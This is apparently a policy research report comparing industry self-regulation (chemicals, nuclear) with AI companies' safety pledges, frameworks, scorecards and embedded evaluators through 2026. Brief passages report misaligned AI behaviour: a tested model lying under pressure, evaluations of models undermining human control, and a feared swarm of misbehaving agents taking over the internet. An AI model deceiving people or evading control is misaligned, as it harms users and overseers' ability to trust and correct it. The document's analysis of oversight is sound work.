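From the mid-2000s the American association required its members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Economists have studied this period less than the years of self-assessment. Certification covers a company's procedures for setting goals and correcting problems but sets no limit on emissions, so a company can pass and still pollute more than its competitors. Expulsion may be more effective than certification. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that Responsible Care attracted the worst polluters, while the forestry industry's programme, which had expelled members, did not.

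Despite this, chemical associations in nearly 70 countries have adopted the programme, so it would look like a success if judged by membership alone.

### The nuclear operators and their inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, and all of them joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident at any plant could lead the public and the regulator to close them all.

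Every two years or so, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant. It watches operators at work, reviews maintenance and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but at a closed annual meeting it tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. An executive whose plant did badly has to face competitors who could suffer as a result. INPO also runs training and sends experts to struggling plants.

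Financial incentives reinforce this pressure. The companies' own mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law can also require every operator to pay more than $150 million for each reactor it owns after an accident at any reactor. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers are best placed to reduce harm when the danger is a catastrophe that strikes people other than the company's customers. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a similar insurer for AI developers.

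INPO's warnings get their force from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had identified many of the problems, but it took the NRC's order to make the company act.

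### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants have run much better since 1980, with no second meltdown. A typical reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and now often has none. Plants produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent since the early 2000s.

INPO was not the only cause of these improvements. The NRC tightened its own rules after the Three Mile Island accident and stationed more inspectors at the plants. Companies also had a commercial motive to improve, because a closed reactor can cost its owner around a million dollars a day. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that reactors performed better after electricity markets opened to competition and a few companies bought many of the plants. Because every operator joined INPO at once, its members cannot be compared with non-members, as Responsible Care's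 could.

The lack of meltdowns is weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1979. Even if each reactor had a one in 4,000 chance of a meltdown each year, a higher risk than regulators would accept, there would be about a 37 percent chance of no meltdowns in that time. Shutdowns and equipment failures are better evidence because they are more common. Both fell greatly, although they measure reliability as much as safety.

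INPO's reports are secret, so nobody outside the industry and the regulator can check whether a rating was too generous. INPO's defenders say that plant managers speak frankly only in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had asked for them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years.

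INPO probably helped, under a regulator that could close a plant, but nobody can say by how much. Its method spread after the Chernobyl disaster. In 1989, nuclear operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which all commercial operators have joined.

### What the stronger regimes had in common

| Regime | Penalty for staying out | Outside checking | Help for the slow |
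|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of trade in controlled substances | Self-reported data, which scientists can compare with air measurements | Ten-year delay and a fund |
| Anti-Bribery Convention | None for states; American prosecutors can reach some foreign companies | Published reviews by other governments | Little |
| Responsible Care | Loss of trade association membership | None at first; auditors from the mid-2000s | Shared guidance |
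| INPO | Loss of mutual insurance and closer attention from the regulator | Inspectors from INPO and other companies, and the NRC | Training and expert visits |

The closest comparison is between Responsible Care, for chemical companies, and INPO, for nuclear operators. Companies set up both American programmes after a disaster because they feared for their whole industry's reputation. INPO sent inspectors from the start, its members paid more for insurance if they performed badly, and one agency could close any nuclear plant. Responsible Care had none of these for more than a decade. There were also fewer nuclear operators, and they sold electricity mostly in separate regions, so an operator that spent more on safety seldom lost customers to another, whereas chemical companies competed directly.

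Unlike the anti-bribery convention, the Montreal Protocol had a penalty suited to its problem, because CFCs have to cross a border to be sold abroad and customs officers can identify them. Both the company that pays a bribe and the official who accepts it want to keep it secret, so the convention's members could check one another's laws far more easily than their companies' conduct.

Outside checking therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The Anti-Bribery Convention has had thorough, public reviews for more than twenty years, yet most members still enforce it weakly. Giving laggards help matters when they lack the means to comply, as China and India said they did with CFCs. Help would have done little to improve enforcement in the rich countries that neglected the bribery convention, since they could afford prosecutors but chose not to use them.

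For AI developers, the order of events may matter as much as the design of the regime. Fear of another accident persuaded nuclear operators to accept inspection within nine months of Three Mile Island, and they already had a regulator, the NRC, with the power to close them. Trout expects that an AI accident on that scale would also damage the whole industry's reputation. But AI developers compete for the same customers, as chemical companies did, and no American agency has the NRC's standing power to shut them down.

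## Have AI companies kept their joint pledges, and did late signers catch up?

Nobody inspected the companies that signed the first joint AI pledges, just as nobody inspected signers in the early years of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from researchers who compared the pledges with documents the companies chose to publish.

### Two sets of promises

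On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have staff and outside experts attack each model before release and look for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share safety information with one another and with governments, and to guard their models' weights, or trained parameters. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish each model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the announcement, contains no deadlines or arrangements for checking compliance.

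In September 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI also signed, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed and had almost no obligations. The September commitments covered any model more powerful than the signer's own best, so even a company far from the frontier took on some obligations.

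Four developers made a narrower promise to the UK at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, agreeing to let it test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The next joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, was more specific. Sixteen companies signed it on May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House pledge. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later: Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax.

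Each signer promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach but had to explain why publicly. The deadline and the public document made this pledge much easier to check than the one to the White House.

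### The White House scorecard

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the text. One question was whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its models. Two researchers separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

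The sixteen companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. No other company scored above 53. Apple came last with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17 percent in the paper's summary, which gives Palantir no marks, and 23 percent in its detailed results, which give it full marks. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Some may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret, but at least one company disclosed each of the three measures that the researchers looked for, so some disclosure is possible.

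Half the companies also scored zero on the pledge to reward outsiders who report flaws, and the average score was 34 percent. Secrecy is a poor excuse for the low scores, because a reward works only if people know about it.

As in the chemical industry, companies did most where the promise already suited their interests. All sixteen published what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shared non-public information with the US government, through testing agreements with the body now called CAISI. The highest average score, 92 percent, was for making AI-generated sound and images recognisable, but half the companies earned full marks only because they made no models of that kind.

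### Did signing make the difference?

The July 2023 signers averaged 69 percent and the September signers 45 percent. Excluding the pledge on sound and images, where companies got many points without earning them, lowers the averages to about 64 and 37 percent and widens the gap slightly. Both groups had more than 15 months to meet the pledges, so lack of time explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the pledges better.

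Inflection's score supports this. It signed on the first day but scored 37 percent, level with the weakest September signers. Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024, and signing early did not make up for that loss. The other six July signers, which averaged 74 percent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but these companies also had the most advanced models and the largest safety teams.

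Several September signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell software that uses AI. A company that seldom trains frontier models has to do little to keep a promise to guard their weights. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving such different companies the same text.

Most of the gap therefore probably reflects which companies signed first rather than the effect of signing. The pledges may still have had an effect, but nobody scored the companies before July 2023 or compared them with similar companies that never signed. King and Lenox could make both comparisons for chemical plants only because the law required the plants to report their releases, and AI companies had no such duty.

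### Who published a framework

Four months after Seoul, only four companies had published frameworks, and 13 of the 16 signers had yet to do so, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The March 2025 edition already included Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, so the Paris deadline probably sped up publication. However, xAI had published only a draft by then, and its full framework came six months late.

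Eight of the twenty signers are missing from METR's list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) named six that had broken the promise: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are IBM and Samsung. All three Chinese signers are among the eight, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. The Seoul pledge had a wider membership than the White House one, but no Chinese developer published the thresholds it had promised.

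Some of the twelve frameworks lacked elements that the Seoul text described. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), and Cohere had none.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scored 0 on a criterion it never mentioned, 25 or 50 for partial treatment, and 100 for exemplary treatment. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

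Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The researchers also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, which gave a total of 54 percent. A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying what its rivals had already written, but it would still lack nearly half of what the researchers expect from a high-risk industry.

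Companies had the most room to improve by copying one another in governance, where the combined best was 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Only G42 had set up a formal management committee for AI risk, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for its framework. Other industries have had such arrangements for decades, so AI companies did not need to invent them. In measuring risk, the combined best was only 39 percent, and it may be that no AI company yet knows how to do this well.

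This weakens the hope that pioneers' methods will spread because they are easy to copy. The pioneers' texts were public, yet most later publishers wrote weaker ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies METR had compared in August 2024, averaged 29 percent, while the other nine companies averaged 16. But G42 scored 24 and Meta 21, both just ahead of Google DeepMind's 20. SaferAI, which gave the scores, had helped G42 write its framework. G42's result may show the value of expert help, or only that companies score better when the assessor has helped them prepare.

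Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were grading them, and both revisions lowered some of their scores. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one danger point partly as AI roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but the new version mentions only a substantial acceleration over historical rates. It also replaced the names of the three internal councils that might review its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

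Neither company clearly justified these changes, although the Seoul signers had promised to give their reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic did explain at length why it was dropping its pledge to pause alone. A company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text, but outsiders cannot tell when this happens.

### Who moved between December 2025 and summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. The index is broader than the framework study, as it also covers testing, actual harms, whistleblower protection and lobbying. The table shows its grades beside the framework scores from Stelling and colleagues.

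| Company | Signed Seoul pledge | Framework score | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework | D | D− |
| Alibaba | No | No framework | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | D | F |
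| Mistral | Yes | No framework | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, rising from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities and criticised its chatbot, Grok, for reportedly producing sexual images of children. Three other companies slipped, and three did not change.

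These grade changes are small, and the scale is coarse. The institute also added a reviewer to the panel and two new indicators, on safety incidents and on military work. Either change could have lowered a grade even if a company's conduct stayed the same. Meta's improvement is the best example of a company that had lagged behind catching up, but it came as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, and the institute links the industry's fuller frameworks to those deadlines.

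Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but, like the non-signers Alibaba and DeepSeek, have published no framework. The index's panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− for safety frameworks, and Mistral and DeepSeek an F. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the pledge appears to have made no difference to whether Z.ai and Mistral published the framework it required.

### When a model was due to ship

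Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases in which a framework might have delayed a release. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work alone for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for this ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven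 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model the same month. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised fresh evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that Google had run additional ones confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that users had already had access to that model for a week. If Google did run the extra tests, it failed only in publishing them.

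xAI's case is the plainest. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher counters that a model that acts on its own, as coding models do, is arguably more dangerous if it deceives people. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

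xAI also appears to have removed limits that it would have exceeded. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, surpassed thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

In all three of Gallagher's cases, the company argued that the rule did not cover the model, and no independent body could decide whether it was right. xAI's breach was the easiest to spot because xAI had written down a number. Outsiders have a harder time winning disputes over phrases such as "material increase", so a company that wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to write vague rules. Gallagher's organisation looks for broken promises, so its cases don't show how often companies follow a framework when it is against their interests. Companies may also have held back models without telling anyone.

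### How far to trust the scores

All three scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish. Apart from the promise to report on their models, the White House pledges did not require signers to publish evidence of compliance. Large companies with many researchers also publish more, which may explain part of the Frontier Model Forum members' lead over the rest. Stelling and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by grading only the frameworks, but under that method a company that writes good promises and ignores them scores higher than a careful company that writes little.

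The graders also have views on policy. The Future of Life Institute wants much stricter control of AI, and its index records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised. SaferAI chose and weighted its own criteria, and the researchers describe their standard as aspirational. Strict grading lowers every company's score, so the median of 18 percent reflects how far the companies fall short of one demanding ideal more than how dangerous they are. Comparisons between companies are more reliable, because the same standard applies to all.

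OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places in all three scorecards, while the order of Google and Meta depends on whether the graders look at frameworks alone or at wider conduct. The agreement on the top two is weaker evidence than it looks because the index's section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, although the index's own panel sets the grades.

An independent auditor with access to a company's internal records could tell whether its practices are better or worse than its documentation suggests. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

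## What do AI companies do with their own safety policies when rivals do less?

Anthropic wrote the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised that once a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, Anthropic would not train or release more capable models until the matching safeguards were ready. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, so Anthropic was in the position of the lone adopter in the ten-actor example.

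In February 2026 Anthropic took the promise back and gave its rivals' behaviour as a main reason.

### From a pledge to pause to a set of plans

Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. In 2023 it described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic loosened its policy in small steps before the large one, as the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it kept its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but allowed six months of improvements between full rounds of testing instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, it decided that level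 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, saying, for example, that testing every three months had led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also added some requirements, including a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a rewrite dated February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. For models that greatly speed up AI research, the company's own plans include ambitious security projects, a central log of all critical development work that AI systems check for problems, and regular tests of how its models behave. The industry standards are much stricter and would require a developer to be able to argue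 convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it will promote these standards but cannot commit to meeting them alone.

Its main reason was the collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Second, the US government had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels were beyond any single company. It cited the think tank RAND,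 which had concluded that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was not yet possible. Anthropic could have defined level 4 loosely enough to meet easily, but thought that this would defeat the purpose.

In place of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has met at least one of them early: in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of the target date.

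*Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge, and critics argued that the company had broken the policy's central promise. They had a good case, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. The company also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, gave a more mixed assessment and noted that Anthropic had not lowered its existing safeguards. The new policy commits the company to maintain or improve its level 3 protections. Like Basel III, the policy kept the requirement already in force and relaxed the more demanding part still to come.

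Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose its board, the power to demand an external review of its safety reports. In July it narrowed the group of staff entitled to see those reports unredacted, from all regular-clearance employees to at least 200. The July version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

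### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy still requires delay in a few cases, all of which depend on what competitors do. These requirements apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it must match or exceed those measures, and delay until it does. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to copy it but need not delay.

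Suppose four companies have such models and only one, a competitor of Anthropic, lacks strong safety measures. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because of that competitor. Appendix A then requires no delay in the situation that worried Anthropic in February. It works like a participation clause set at 100 percent, under which one holdout releases everyone else. A lower bar, such as strong safety measures at most competitors, would have bound Anthropic in more cases but left it more exposed to the holdout.

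Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and it admits it will often lack the information to know. An April revision added that the company might consider pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to its managers.

If Anthropic believes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, the policy also lets it justify continuing partly on the ground that rivals' models pose the risk anyway. It must then publish a comparison with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to press for regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the trust must all approve the decision.

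### How other developers write about careless rivals

Other companies had already made their policies depend on what competitors do. The table compares Anthropic's Appendix A with clauses from 2025 versions of three other frameworks.

| Framework | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, within limits |
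| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Google may not apply all of its own protocols |
| Meta, February 2025 | Attackers could already cause the same catastrophe without Meta's model | The model stays below Meta's strictest threshold, which covers only harm it would "uniquely enable" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its rivals are careful | Anthropic must delay until it meets the required standard |

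Most of these clauses let a company do less when others do less, but Anthropic's appendix requires it to do more when others do more. Anthropic's separate argument about rivals' risk can also allow it to do less when they do less.

OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before lowering a safeguard, it must confirm that the rival's release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival and announce the change, so outsiders would know if it had used the clause. Google DeepMind's reasoning was closer to Anthropic's in 2026. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every developer applies them.

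Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, three companies score 90, and a fourth releases a model that scores 20. If those three all had a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the fourth. The test of overall risk might not stop them, because weaker safeguards elsewhere add little danger once attackers can use the fourth company's model. The effect would be hardest to reverse if the fourth company had published its model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

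### Pacing the frontier

By the summer of 2026 some developers were asking for a way to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic backed a pause on AI development, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed in July and also did not call for an immediate slowdown.

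In September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next models. The Hugging Face breach had also shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do, and Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

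The plan had three steps. First, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, roughly the same as an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers.

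This fits the company's February decision better than it may seem. A developer that lets inspectors in gives up some secrecy and staff time, but one that stops development falls behind its rivals. Anthropic acted alone on inspections and left the steps that would set it back more to coordination.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October METR received employee-like access and the right to publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also became evaluators. A month earlier, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had asked that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture appears not to meet that condition, since it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

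### What the rivals did

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators the same kind of access the weekend Amodei's essay appeared. Two months later, on November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These arrangements differ from METR's at Anthropic, which Syzov (2026) described in a Ukrainian article on Anthropic's employee-level access for outside researchers. The table compares METR's Anthropic arrangement with Apollo's, the OpenAI pilot whose terms are best known.

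| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff |
| Publishing | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

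Apollo Research's pilot lasts four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers.

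Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

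Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as meeting the White House accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge. Followers in the laboratory games also gave less than their leader, so a follower's weaker commitment doesn't necessarily mean that the leader had no effect.

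The other large developers made more public statements than visible changes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all publicly supported outside evaluators in September, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites their statements. Google, xAI and Meta signed the accord, but signing does not show that an external auditor has started work. Meanwhile, Meta had added detail to its own framework, while xAI and Google DeepMind had removed some of their firmer commitments from theirs.

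### The threshold Anthropic declared met

Under its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats its AI-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

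On November 5 METR published its finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported. METR, which had worked from inside the company, could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's aim of not helping other developers go faster is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

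METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that its July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a safety report dated a day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model had not met it. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the claim in its filing on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

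The policy did not require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic still had to carry out the company plans described above and publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the danger from its own models, every three to six months. The last one appeared in August, so the next is due by about February 2027. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must examine it. The reviewer sees an almost unredacted copy and can publish criticisms. This requirement applies only to models that have crossed the threshold, so it may not take effect until Anthropic has one. METR was already reviewing the reports by agreement.

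Anthropic would have a duty to delay only under Appendix A, and only if it had a clear lead or its rivals were all careful. The leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Under the pledge it held until February, Anthropic would have needed stronger safeguards in place before going further once it crossed such a threshold.

Anthropic still put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei announced on November 30. The delay was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that the run had moved from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.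 Amodei described that rule as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in such a close race, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay looks smaller when compared with METR's estimate. A company moving at twice last year's speed makes 24 months of progress in a year, measured at the old rate. It would still make 21 months of progress if all work stopped for six weeks, and postponing one training run stops much less than that. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have chosen for ordinary engineering reasons, although embedded evaluators might be able to.

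### Does good practice pull rivals up?

Amodei has a theory of why adopting safety practices first should lead rivals to follow, which Anthropic calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. After a few did, Amodei says, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei admits a tension, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

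The mechanism is plausible, since developers compete for a small group of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, without numbers. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since installed comparable filters against biological weapons. Governments were pressing for such policies at the same time, as they were when CAISI's testing agreements spread.

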